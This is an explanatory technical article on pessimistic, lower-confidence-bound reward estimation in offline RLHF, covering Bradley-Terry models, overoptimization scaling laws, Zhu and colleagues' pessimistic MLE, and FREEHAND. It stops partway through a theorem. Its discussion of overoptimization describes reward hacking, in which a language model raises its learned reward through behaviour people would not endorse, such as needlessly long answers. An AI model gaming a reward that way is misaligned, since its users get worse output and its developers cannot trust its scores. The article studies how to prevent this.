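# Lower-confidence-bound reward estimates in offline preference-based reinforcement learning and RLHF

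## What does it mean to score a response by a lower confidence bound on its reward?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system, most often a language model, on people's judgments of its output. People compare pairs of responses, and a second model learns from these comparisons to give any response a numerical score, called its reward. Further training then makes the AI system more likely to produce high-scoring responses. In offline RLHF, the learner has a fixed set of comparisons, with no new ones added during training.

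The learned reward is an estimate that is usually reasonably accurate where comparisons are plentiful but sometimes badly wrong where they are scarce. A lower confidence bound (LCB) is this estimate minus a margin for uncertainty, with the margin wide enough that the true reward probably lies above the result. Pessimism is the principle of choosing the option with the highest lower bound. The options may be single responses or policies. A policy is the rule by which a system acts, which for a language model is its distribution over responses to a prompt.

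### From comparisons to a reward

Each record of preference data holds a prompt, two responses and a note of which one a person preferred. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of such judgments. Two language models were asked who the South African president is. One answered only "Jacob Zuma"; the other named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The record shows that the person preferred the second answer, but it has no grade for either.

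Getting from such records to scores takes an assumption about how preferences arise. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and a person prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal reward split the votes evenly. A response wins 73 percent of the time if its reward is one unit higher than the other's, and 95 percent of the time if it is three units higher.

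Fitting the reward model means finding the reward function under which the recorded choices are most probable, the maximum likelihood estimate (MLE). With $n$ records, in which $y_{w,i}$ won and $y_{l,i}$ lost, it maximizes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i}) - r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big).$$

In practice, developers replace the output layer of a pretrained language model with one that produces a single number, then train the whole model on this objective.

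They can then put the reward model to work in two ways. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, so as to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy being trained and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, usually the model before this stage of training. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It is zero when they agree and grows as $\pi$ gives more probability to responses that $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ would rarely produce. The constant $\tau$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes this divergence. Best-of-n is simpler and does not change the language model. The system samples $n$ responses to the prompt and returns the one with the highest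 reward-model score.

### Why the highest score disappoints

Both procedures look for a maximum among estimates. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that a decision maker who picks the alternative with the highest estimated value should expect to get less than the estimate, even if none of the estimates is biased. If three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation one, the highest estimate averages 0.85. With a hundred such options, it averages about 2.5. Picking the highest estimate favors options with large positive errors as well as options with high value, and the largest error tends to grow with the number of options.

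For language models, the damage can go beyond disappointment. True quality can fall while the learned reward keeps rising, which is called overoptimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure it carefully. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on 100,000 pairs of responses labeled by the gold model, then optimized against the proxies with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n. The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose to a peak and then fell.

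Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, they found that the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

with separate constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method. For best-of-n the peak therefore sits at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and past it every further sample makes the expected result worse. They settled on the best-of-n formula from runs with $n$ up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger proxies and more comparisons both softened the decline. A KL penalty worked much like stopping the training early, and bought no extra gold reward at a given distance, though they warn that this finding may depend on their training settings. The experiment also has a built-in blind spot. A gold model can show how a proxy departs from its labels, but not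 how the labels depart from what people really want.

Why should the true score fall, when the optimizer's curse predicts only a shortfall? Gao and colleagues work through the simplest case, in which the proxy equals the true reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normal. Each extra unit of proxy score then brings, on average,

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

units of true reward. That fraction may be small, but it is never negative. Noise of the same size everywhere wastes part of the optimization and cannot by itself turn a gain into a loss. They put the decline down mainly to responses unlike those on which the reward model trained. Suppose that in the training data longer answers were always better. The reward model may learn that length is good without limit, and optimization will then yield answers far longer than anyone wants, a problem they had in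 fact met in other experiments. Gaining learned reward through behavior that people would not endorse is what the field calls reward hacking.

Reward errors matter most when they vary across responses, so the correction must vary too. Subtracting the same margin from every response would leave the ranking unchanged.

Gao and colleagues did not clearly establish how much a given set of comparisons can improve a policy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) has since provided an answer. In its model, the achievable gain over the reference policy grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed from the reference policy. The law closely fitted the paper's experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. When the number of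 comparisons is the limiting factor, increasing it from a thousand to a million raises the maximum gain by only about 41 percent. This upper bound applies to any way of using the comparisons, including pessimism, which can at best keep a policy from ending up well below the bound.

### Three options and a margin

The lower confidence bound is easiest to see where the learner observes rewards directly. Suppose there are three options, each of which pays 1 or 0 on every try, and the learner has a log of past tries and nothing else. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, analyze a rule for this setting. For an option $a$ with $N(a)$ tries and average reward $\hat r(a)$, the rule picks the largest value of

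$$\hat r(a) - b(a), \qquad b(a) = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2|\mathcal{A}|/\delta)}{2N(a)}},$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of options. The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of bounded quantities strays from its mean. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every option's true reward lies within its margin of the average. For three options and $\delta = 0.05$, a log might give these numbers:

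| Option | Tries | Average reward | Margin | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| B | 100 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| C | 4 | 0.75 | 0.77 | −0.02 | 1.52 |

A greedy learner picks C because it has the highest average reward, with three successes in four tries. But an option whose true reward is only 0.40 would do at least that well about 18 percent of the time. The pessimistic learner picks A because it has the highest lower confidence bound.

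C may of course really be the best of the three, and then pessimism has missed it. What the learner gets in exchange is a guarantee. Call the pessimistic choice $\hat a$ and compare it with any other option $a$. As long as the margins hold,

$$r(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat r(\hat a) - b(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat r(a) - b(a) \;\ge\; r(a) - 2b(a).$$

The middle step follows from the rule for choosing $\hat a$. The loss relative to $a$ is at most twice the margin of $a$, and this bound doesn't depend on the margin of the chosen option. The same argument for the greedy choice ends with $r(a) - b(a) - b(\hat a)$, which still includes the chosen option's margin, and that margin is often wide. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, trace the problem to what they call spurious correlation. The choice and the estimation error come from the same data, so the learner tends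 to choose options whose reward is overestimated. They prove a version of the twice-the-margin bound for decisions made over many steps.

A large dataset does not guarantee that the greedy learner, which chooses the option with the highest average reward in the data, will do well. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that for every dataset size from 500 upward, there is a problem in which the best option supplies more than 90 percent of the data, yet the greedy learner loses nearly 0.3 in expected reward on a scale from 0 to 1. On such problems, the LCB rule's loss shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of records.

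### Why not optimism?

Learners that can collect new data usually do the reverse and choose by the upper bound. Jin and colleagues point out that their penalty is the exploration bonus of online reinforcement learning with its sign flipped. The signs differ because an online learner can correct a bad guess. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) describes online algorithms as experimenting with decisions and observing their effects. Given the table, a learner that chooses by the upper bound would try C. If C's true reward is 0.40, its average drifts down and its margin narrows, and after about forty tries in all its upper bound drops below A's. The learner has then had about three dozen mediocre outcomes, but it has a better estimate of C's reward. An offline learner that settles on C gets no such correction before the policy goes into use.

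It would be too quick to conclude that pessimism is simply the right way to use fixed data. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, put the competing rules into one formula, choosing the option with the largest

$$\hat\mu_i + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_i}},$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is the average reward of option $i$ and $n_i$ its number of tries. A negative $\alpha$ makes the rule pessimistic, zero makes it greedy and a positive value makes it optimistic. Over a wide range of $\alpha$, on both sides of zero, the worst-case loss is the same up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that no rule does best on every problem. If the log consists of many tries of bad options and almost none of good ones, the optimist wins, since nearly anything unfamiliar is an improvement. The pessimist wins when the log contains plenty of tries of at least one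 good option.

The second condition is easier to meet. Xiao and colleagues find that if chance decides which options are well sampled, pessimism has the better loss bound in most cases once there are more than a few options. This condition also seems the more likely of the two for language models, whose preference data usually consist of responses from a model that is already fairly competent. But the data still have to meet it, and the guarantees for learning from comparisons all depend on some version of it.

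### When the data are comparisons

The table above relied on observed rewards, and preference data contain none. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) distinguish RLHF, which uses ordinal judgments, from ordinary offline learning, which uses cardinal rewards. The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, so adding 1,000 to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves each predicted preference unchanged.

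A lower confidence bound on a single response's reward is meaningless, because adding 1,000 to every reward would fit the comparisons equally well. The learner has to subtract a reference reward, such as the reward of a fixed response or the average reward of the reference policy's responses, and compute the lower bound on the difference.

The uncertainty in a response's reward depends on which responses it was compared with, not only on how often it occurs in the data. Suppose people have compared response A with B a thousand times and C with D a thousand times, but have never compared A or B with C or D. The gap between A and B is then well known, but the gap between A and C is unknown unless the reward model can connect them through features they share. Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic estimator derives its margins from the differences that people judged.

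The language-model case is in one respect easier than offline reinforcement learning in general. A robot or a medical treatment policy acts over many steps, so its designer has to estimate both how the world will respond to each action and how good the outcome is. The penalty of Jin and colleagues covers errors in both estimates. Much of the work on RLHF treats a conversation turn as a contextual bandit, a problem in which the system receives a prompt, gives one response and gets a reward. No later state depends on the response, so the only uncertainty is how much people would like it.

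## Why does the best-fitting reward mislead, and how does the pessimistic estimator correct it?

Suppose people have compared response A with response B 900 times and preferred A 540 times. They have compared response C with B only four times and preferred C three times. Nobody has compared A with C. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the best-fitting difference in reward between A or C and B is the log-odds of the observed win rate against B. A's fitted reward therefore exceeds B's by $\ln(540/360) = 0.405$, and C's exceeds B's by $\ln(3/1) = 1.099$. A policy that maximizes the fitted reward returns C.

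The case for C rests on four judgments. If B and C were equally good, C would still win at least three comparisons out of four 31 percent of the time. The survey by Liu and colleagues gives the statistical information in a single comparison, which for one pair of responses comes to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that one of the two wins. With $n$ comparisons of the pair, the standard error of the reward difference is then about $1/\sqrt{np(1-p)}$, or 0.068 for A and 1.155 for C. Subtracting 1.645 standard errors, which leaves roughly a 5 percent chance that a given bound is too high, gives 0.29 for A and −0.80 for C. A learner that goes by the lower bounds returns A. (The normal approximation is crude for four comparisons. An exact calculation puts C's bound at about −1.1, which doesn't change the choice.)

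With three responses, a learner can work out these margins pair by pair. A language model can produce far more responses than anyone could compare, so the reward model and the margins both have to generalize from some responses to others.

### What the comparisons measure

Zhu and colleagues solve this problem for rewards that are linear in a fixed set of features:

$$r_\theta(x,y) = \theta^\top \phi(x,y).$$

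Here $\phi(x,y)$ is a list of $d$ numbers describing the prompt and response, called the feature vector, and $\theta$ is a list of $d$ weights. In a language model, $\phi$ would be the output of the last hidden layer and $\theta$ the final layer that turns it into a score. The dimension $d$ is then large, at 4,096 for the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA and 8,192 for the 70-billion-parameter version. In the theory, $\phi$ is fixed and only $\theta$ is learned. The other assumptions are that no feature vector is longer than $L$, that the true weight vector is no longer than $B$, and that the weights sum to zero.

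For the $i$-th comparison, let $z_i = \phi(x_i,y_{w,i}) - \phi(x_i,y_{l,i})$ be the difference between the winner's features and the loser's. The Bradley-Terry probability of that outcome is $\sigma(\theta^\top z_i)$, so fitting $\theta$ by maximum likelihood amounts to logistic regression on feature differences. A single matrix summarizes which differences people judged:

$$\Sigma_{\mathcal D} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i z_i^\top.$$

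For any unit vector $u$ in feature space, $u^\top \Sigma_{\mathcal D}\, u$ is the average squared difference between the compared responses along $u$. If every pair in the dataset had two responses of equal length, this quantity would be zero for a length feature, and we couldn't learn how much people care about length from any number of such comparisons.

Zhu and colleagues' first result, their Lemma 3.1, bounds the error of the fitted weights $\hat\theta$ relative to the true weights $\theta^\star$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

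$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^\star\|_{\Sigma_{\mathcal D}+\lambda I} \;\le\; f, \qquad f = C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n} + \lambda B^2}.$$

The notation $\|u\|_M$ means $\sqrt{u^\top M u}$, so the left side counts an error heavily in directions that the comparisons tested often and lightly in directions that they hardly tested. $C$ is an unspecified constant, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ is a small positive number that keeps the matrix invertible. The last symbol, $\gamma$, is the smallest slope that the sigmoid can have under the assumptions:

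$$\gamma = \frac{1}{2 + e^{2LB} + e^{-2LB}}.$$

(The lemma as printed has $LB$ in the exponents. The proof needs $2LB$, because two rewards that both lie between $-LB$ and $LB$ can differ by twice that.)

The lemma follows from comparing noise with curvature. The average log-likelihood peaks at $\hat\theta$, and its curvature along a direction $u$ is at least $\gamma\, u^\top\Sigma_{\mathcal D}\,u$. Randomness in people's $n$ choices gives the log-likelihood a nonzero slope at $\theta^\star$, of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ in the matching norm. This slope moves the peak only slightly away from $\theta^\star$ in directions where the peak is sharp, but can move it far in directions where the peak is nearly flat.

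### The pessimistic value

The lemma gives a confidence set $\Theta$, which contains all permitted weight vectors within distance $f$ of $\hat\theta$ in this norm. The set is an ellipsoid centered on the best fit. It extends $f/\sqrt{s+\lambda}$ to each side along a principal axis where $\Sigma_{\mathcal D}$ has eigenvalue $s$. If we ignore $\lambda$, an eigenvalue 100 times smaller makes the axis ten times longer.

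Pessimistic MLE, the algorithm that Zhu and colleagues propose, scores a policy by its expected reward under the least favorable weights in the ellipsoid. Write $\bar\phi_\pi$ for the average feature vector of the responses that policy $\pi$ gives, taken over the distribution of prompts. Then

$$\hat J(\pi) = \min_{\theta\in\Theta}\, \theta^\top(\bar\phi_\pi - v) = \hat\theta^\top(\bar\phi_\pi - v) \;-\; f\,\big\|\bar\phi_\pi - v\big\|_{(\Sigma_{\mathcal D}+\lambda I)^{-1}},$$

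and the algorithm returns the policy with the highest $\hat J$. The vector $v$ holds the features of the reference point. The first term on the right is the fitted reward relative to that reference, and the second is the margin.

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the most damaging weight error of size $f$ lowers the score by exactly the margin, which gives the closed form. The closed form can fall somewhat below the minimum when part of the ellipsoid lies outside the permitted weights, but it is still a valid lower bound.

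The opening example is a special case in which each response has its own feature, so that its weight is its reward, and B is the reference. C's margin is then 15 times as wide as A's (the square root of 900/4). The ratio of the standard errors was 17 because they also depend on how lopsided each pair's results were.

The pessimistic estimator takes the minimum after averaging over prompts, so it evaluates the whole policy under a single unfavorable weight vector. Errors that make the policy look better on some prompts and worse on others therefore partly cancel. Subtracting a separate margin from each response's reward is simpler to compute, but by the triangle inequality, the average of those margins is at least as large as the margin for the average reward.

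### Why the loss depends only on the target

Let $J(\pi)$ be the true expected reward of a policy, $\pi^\star$ the best policy and $\hat\pi$ the one that pessimistic MLE returns. Theorem 3.2 states that for any $\lambda>0$ and any reference vector $v$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 2f\,\big\|\bar\phi_{\pi^\star} - v\big\|_{(\Sigma_{\mathcal D}+\lambda I)^{-1}}.$$

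(The factor of 2 comes from the proof. The printed theorem absorbs it into $C$.)

The proof starts from the lemma, which puts the true weights inside the ellipsoid with probability at least $1-\delta$. When they are inside, the minimum over the ellipsoid cannot exceed the value under the true weights, so $\hat J(\pi)$ is a valid lower bound for every policy at once. Writing $J'(\pi) = J(\pi) - \theta^{\star\top}v$ for true reward relative to the reference,

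$$J'(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \hat J(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \hat J(\pi^\star) \;\ge\; J'(\pi^\star) - 2f\,\big\|\bar\phi_{\pi^\star} - v\big\|_{(\Sigma_{\mathcal D}+\lambda I)^{-1}}.$$

The middle inequality holds because the algorithm chose $\hat\pi$ to maximize $\hat J$. The last holds because the fitted value of $\pi^\star$ can be at most one margin below its true value, and the algorithm subtracts another margin. The loss is therefore at most the full width of the confidence interval at $\pi^\star$. The reference reward cancels because it appears on both sides.

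This is the twice-the-margin argument from the three-option log, with an ellipsoid in place of separate intervals. Zhu and colleagues note that the guarantee also holds with any other policy substituted for $\pi^\star$, so if the data cover the best policy badly but a decent one well, there is still a useful guarantee against the decent policy.

The norm on the right is the coverage coefficient for linear rewards. It is large when the target policy's responses differ from the reference in ways that people rarely judged.

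The bound's numerical value is close to useless for a language model. With $d = 4{,}096$ features, 100,000 comparisons and reward differences of at most 3 (a 95 percent win rate), $\sqrt{d/n}/\gamma$ is about 4.5. Even if the coverage coefficient and $C$ are both 1, the bound on the loss exceeds the largest possible loss. Much of this looseness comes from using $\gamma$, which amounts to assuming that every comparison is as uninformative as the most lopsided one. More recent analyses use the data's actual curvature instead. *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (2025) shrinks the confidence set in this way by a factor of $\sqrt{\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ is the counterpart of $1/\gamma$. The form of the penalty and the dependence on coverage are the main things that carry over to practice.

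The ellipsoid also accounts for only the noise in a finite number of choices. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use the same pessimistic rule and warn that the fitted reward may be systematically biased if the fixed features cannot express what people prefer. More comparisons would shrink the ellipsoid without removing that bias, so the true reward could end up well outside it.

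### More data, same loss

The best-fitting weights converge, in the sense of the lemma. One might expect that a policy that simply maximizes the fitted reward would then converge too. Zhu and colleagues' Theorem 3.9 shows that it need not, with one prompt, four responses and the true weights $\theta^\star = (-1,\ 0.1,\ 0.9)$:

| Response | Features | True reward | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | $n-1$ with $a_2$ |
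| $a_2$ | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | $n-1$ with $a_1$, one with $a_3$ |
| $a_3$ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | one with $a_2$ |
| $a_4$ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | none |

The features of $a_1$ and $a_2$ differ only in the second entry, so the $n-1$ comparisons between them measure only the second weight. The only evidence about the first weight is the single comparison of $a_2$ with $a_3$. Although the reward of $a_2$ is one unit lower, people prefer it with probability $\sigma(-1)$, about 27 percent. When they do, the best fit makes the first weight positive.

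Responses $a_1$ and $a_4$ differ only in the first feature, so a positive first weight ranks $a_1$ above $a_4$. The greedy policy then returns $a_1$ or $a_2$ and loses at least 1 unit of reward. Zhu and colleagues multiply a 0.26 chance of the misleading judgment by a 0.5 chance that the other comparisons turn out typically, to get an expected loss of at least 0.13. They state the theorem as a loss of at least 0.1 for every $n$ above 1. The written proof covers $n$ above 500, but smaller samples fail in the same way.

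Raising $n$ doesn't help, because all the additional comparisons are between $a_1$ and $a_2$. This is consistent with the lemma, because its norm multiplies the squared error in the first weight by only $1/n$, so a large error there adds less to the norm as the dataset grows.

The pessimistic estimator handles this case well. Zhu and colleagues take $v = 0$, which makes $a_3$ the reference. The scores of $a_1$ and $a_2$ relative to $a_3$ depend on the first weight, and their margins stay wide however large $n$ becomes. The score of $a_4$ depends only on the second weight. Nobody compared $a_4$ with anything, but its features are exactly the difference between those of two bad responses that people compared many times, which is enough to estimate its score well. The coverage coefficient of $a_4$ is $\sqrt{n/(n-1)}$, practically 1 (the paper omits the square root, with no effect on the result),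 so the bound on the loss falls as $1/\sqrt n$.

Pessimism still delays the choice of the better action here. If the margins are 1.645 standard errors and the estimate equals the true value, the lower bound for $a_4$ rises above zero only after about 1,100 comparisons. Until then, the learner returns $a_3$ and loses 0.1.

Zhu and colleagues simulated this example with 10 to 500 comparisons, repeating each size 100 times. The pessimistic policy's loss shrank toward zero, while the greedy policy kept performing badly even though the fitted weights converged in the lemma's norm. Liu, Shi and Sun ran a similar simulation in which the learner chose the most informative comparisons to ask about. The greedy policy's loss stayed constant while the error of the fitted weights fell.

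How much the separation matters depends on how common such gaps in the data are. The construction needs one direction that is tested by only a single comparison, however large the dataset grows. If each direction were tested by a fixed share of the comparisons, $\hat\theta$ would approach $\theta^\star$ in all of them and the greedy policy would eventually do well too. Zhu and colleagues remark, in a related setting, that good coverage of all directions makes pessimism unnecessary. But with thousands of features and an optimizer that can produce unusual responses, some direction seems likely to be nearly untested.

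They also connect the theorem to the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured. The mechanism is plausibly the same, but the theorem concerns a policy that fully maximizes the fitted reward, whereas Gao and colleagues optimized theirs gradually.

### How close this comes to the best possible

A better algorithm could not improve much on the rate. Consider all problems in which the coverage coefficient of the best policy is at most $\Lambda$, with $v=0$. Theorem 3.10 shows that for $d > 6$, $\Lambda \ge 2$ and $n$ at least a constant times $d\Lambda^2$, there is a choice of features for which every method, pessimistic or not, loses at least

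$$c\,\Lambda\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

on some problem in the class, where $c$ is a constant.

The proof builds $d/3$ separate prompts with three responses each. On every prompt, people often compare the second response with the third but seldom compare the first with the third. The first response is either slightly better or slightly worse than the second. When this gap is of order $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$, there are too few comparisons involving the first response to tell reliably which case holds, so any method will guess wrong on a good share of the prompts.

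Pessimistic MLE matches this rate in $n$, $d$ and $\Lambda$, but not in the scale of the rewards, because its upper bound contains $1/\gamma$ and the lower bound does not. The condition $\Lambda \ge 2$ excludes unusually good data. When rewards are observable and the best option supplies more than half the records, Rashidinejad and colleagues show that the loss from picking the most frequent option shrinks exponentially with the number of records, while their bound on the loss of the lower-confidence-bound rule shrinks only as one over the square root of that number.

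These theorems are consistent with the finding by Xiao and colleagues that greedy, optimistic and pessimistic rules have nearly the same worst-case loss, because the two results take the worst case over different sets of problems. Xiao and colleagues include problems in which the data barely cover the best option, and no rule can do well on those. Zhu and colleagues consider only problems with a well-covered best policy, where the greedy rule can still fail. *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using $\ell_p$ Confidence Sets* (Li, Ma and Srebro, 2022) proves a similar separation for observed rewards and draws the same distinction.

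A developer may care about average performance rather than the worst case. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) compares greedy and pessimistic policies by their average performance over many simulated problems drawn from a known prior, and finds that the greedy policy does better. This fits Bayesian decision theory, in which the choice with the highest posterior mean reward has the highest expected reward. But this greedy policy maximizes the posterior mean rather than a maximum-likelihood fit, and the posterior mean already pulls poorly supported rewards toward the prior.

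In the opening example, suppose that reward differences from B have a normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5. C's estimate then drops from 1.10 to about 0.17 while A's stays near 0.40, so the Bayesian learner also returns A. With a prior standard deviation of 1, C's estimate is 0.47 and the learner returns C. Choosing by the posterior mean therefore depends on getting the prior roughly right, a requirement the lower confidence bound avoids because it doesn't use a prior.

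Annotators often rank several responses instead of judging a pair. Zhu and colleagues extend the results to rankings of $K$ responses with the Plackett-Luce model, in which a person picks the top response with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, then picks the next from those remaining in the same way until all are ranked. A developer can fit the likelihood of the whole ranking or split the ranking into $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, an early RLHF-trained language model. Both estimators converge and give good policies when combined with pessimism. The whole-ranking fit has the smaller variance in large samples. It also had the smaller error in simulations with rankings of four and nine responses, and the gap was larger for nine.

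### Choosing the reference point

Everything so far has treated the reference vector $v$ as given. Zhu and colleagues write that subtracting a constant vector does not change the resulting policy, and *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* repeats the point. This is true of the greedy policy, since the same number comes off every score. For the pessimistic policy it is false, because the margin depends on the distance from $v$. The opening example shows how much can change. The entries below are lower bounds, again at 1.645 standard errors, on each response's reward minus the reference's:

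| Response | Reference A | Reference B | Reference C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.29 | −2.60 |
| B | −0.52 | 0 | −3.00 |
| C | −1.21 | −0.80 | 0 |

With A or B as the reference, the learner returns A. With C as the reference, it returns C.

This happens because the reference response, C, is compared with itself, so its score is exactly zero whatever the data. Another response ranks above C only if its lower bound is above zero. Uncertainty about C therefore lowers the other responses' scores but not C's own. The fitted difference between A and C is −0.69. Nobody compared the two directly, so the standard error of this difference combines the uncertainty of both comparisons with B and comes to 1.157. Subtracting the resulting penalty of 1.90 from −0.69 gives A a score of −2.60.

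Theorem 3.2 holds for any reference $v$, including C, but with C it guarantees very little. If A is the policy to match, the permitted loss is twice A's margin, or 0.22 with B as the reference and 3.8 with C.

Zhu and colleagues illustrate the same danger with feature vectors. Suppose one response has features (1, 1), another has (1, 0), and people compare only these two. The responses share the first feature, so the comparisons give no information about its weight. With $v = 0$, the margin for the first response involves that unknown weight and grows without limit as $\lambda$ approaches zero. If $v$ is instead set to the second response's features, the shared feature cancels and the coverage coefficient is at most 1. As a rule of thumb, they set $v$ to the feature vector that appears most often in the data.

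Assuming that the weights sum to zero doesn't always solve this problem. Liu, Shi and Sun give an example with three features, two of which depend only on the prompt. Comparing two responses to the same prompt then reveals only the third weight, and the sum-to-zero condition doesn't determine the other two. Those two weights cannot affect which response is better, so it is sensible to let them cancel.

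Subtracting the reference policy's average does this. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) uses this form of the pessimistic algorithm, taking the minimum of the difference between a policy's expected reward and that of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. In the notation above, it sets $v = \bar\phi_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}$. The score can then be read as the improvement over the reference policy that the data can support. The reference policy scores zero, so if it is among the candidates, the chosen policy is at least as good with probability $1-\delta$. The data usually cover the reference policy well if it produced the compared responses, but they may not if other models did, and the reference can then end up in the position of C.

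Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, apply the same subtraction to each prompt, using numerical ratings instead of comparisons. They subtract the reference policy's average reward on a prompt from the reward of each response to it, which leaves the differences in reward between those responses unchanged. They show that a small error in these centered rewards is enough to bound the loss of a greedy or a pessimistic policy.

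Even with a well-covered reference, the learner must choose what to guard against. Jiang and Xie give an example in which maximizing the worst-case reward and minimizing the worst-case regret, the shortfall from the best available option, lead to different choices, as they do here. If the learner returns A, C could be better by as much as 0.69 + 1.90, or about 2.60. If it returns C, A could be better by at most 1.21 and B by at most 0.80. A learner that minimizes worst-case regret would therefore choose C, based on four comparisons. Pessimism relative to B leads to A because the criterion is whether a response is reliably better than B, regardless of how much better C might have been.

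## What must the comparisons cover for the guarantees to hold?

The linear estimator measures coverage with a fixed list of features. A neural reward model learns its features as it trains, so there is no fixed matrix from which to compute a margin. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar guarantee for any class of reward functions. Its algorithm, FREEHAND, builds its confidence set directly from the likelihood of the recorded choices.

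FREEHAND also handles behavior over many steps. A trajectory $\tau$ is a sequence of $H$ states and actions, such as a robot's movements or the turns of a conversation. A single response to a prompt is the case $H=1$. People compare whole trajectories, and each trajectory has a reward $r(\tau)$ between 0 and $r_{\max}$. In each of the $n$ recorded pairs, one trajectory comes from a distribution $\mu_0$ and the other from $\mu_1$.

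### From a likelihood threshold to a policy

The algorithm starts with a class $\mathcal G$ of candidate reward functions, for instance all those that a given neural network can represent. It finds the maximum likelihood estimate $\hat r$ within this class, then keeps every candidate that explains the choices almost as well. Writing $\ell(r)$ for the log-likelihood of the recorded choices under $r$, the confidence set is

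$$\mathcal R = \{\, r \in \mathcal G : \ell(r) \ge \ell(\hat r) - \zeta \,\},$$

where $\zeta$ is the permitted slack. FREEHAND then returns the policy with the best worst-case reward relative to a reference distribution $\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}$ over trajectories:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{r\in\mathcal R}\; \Big( J(\pi; r) - \mathbb E_{\tau\sim\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r(\tau)] \Big).$$

Here $J(\pi;r)$ is the expected reward of $\pi$ under $r$.

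In the earlier example, A beat B in 540 of 900 comparisons and C beat B in three of four. With $\zeta = 1.35$, the set allows A's reward to exceed B's by anything from 0.29 to 0.52, and C's to exceed B's by anything from −0.63 to 3.48. C's range is lopsided because four comparisons can't rule out that C nearly always beats B. With B as the reference, FREEHAND returns A, as the linear estimator did.

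The slack must be large enough to keep the true reward $r^\star$ in the set. For one wrong reward function fixed in advance, the probability that it makes the recorded choices at least $K$ times as likely as $r^\star$ does is at most $1/K$, because the likelihood ratio averages 1 when $r^\star$ generates the choices. With $\mathcal N$ wrong candidates, the probability that any of them does so is at most $\mathcal N/K$. Setting $K = \mathcal N/\delta$ keeps this probability at or below $\delta$ and gives a slack of $\log(\mathcal N/\delta)$, which is Zhan and colleagues' choice up to a constant. A neural network can represent infinitely many functions, so they take $\mathcal N$ to be a bracketing number, roughly the number of candidates that predict noticeably different preferences. For linear rewards with $d$ features, $\log\mathcal N$ is of order $d\log n$.

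Their Theorem 1 compares the result with any target policy $\pi_{\mathrm{tar}}$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi_{\mathrm{tar}}) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; c\; C_r\,\kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}{n}}.$$

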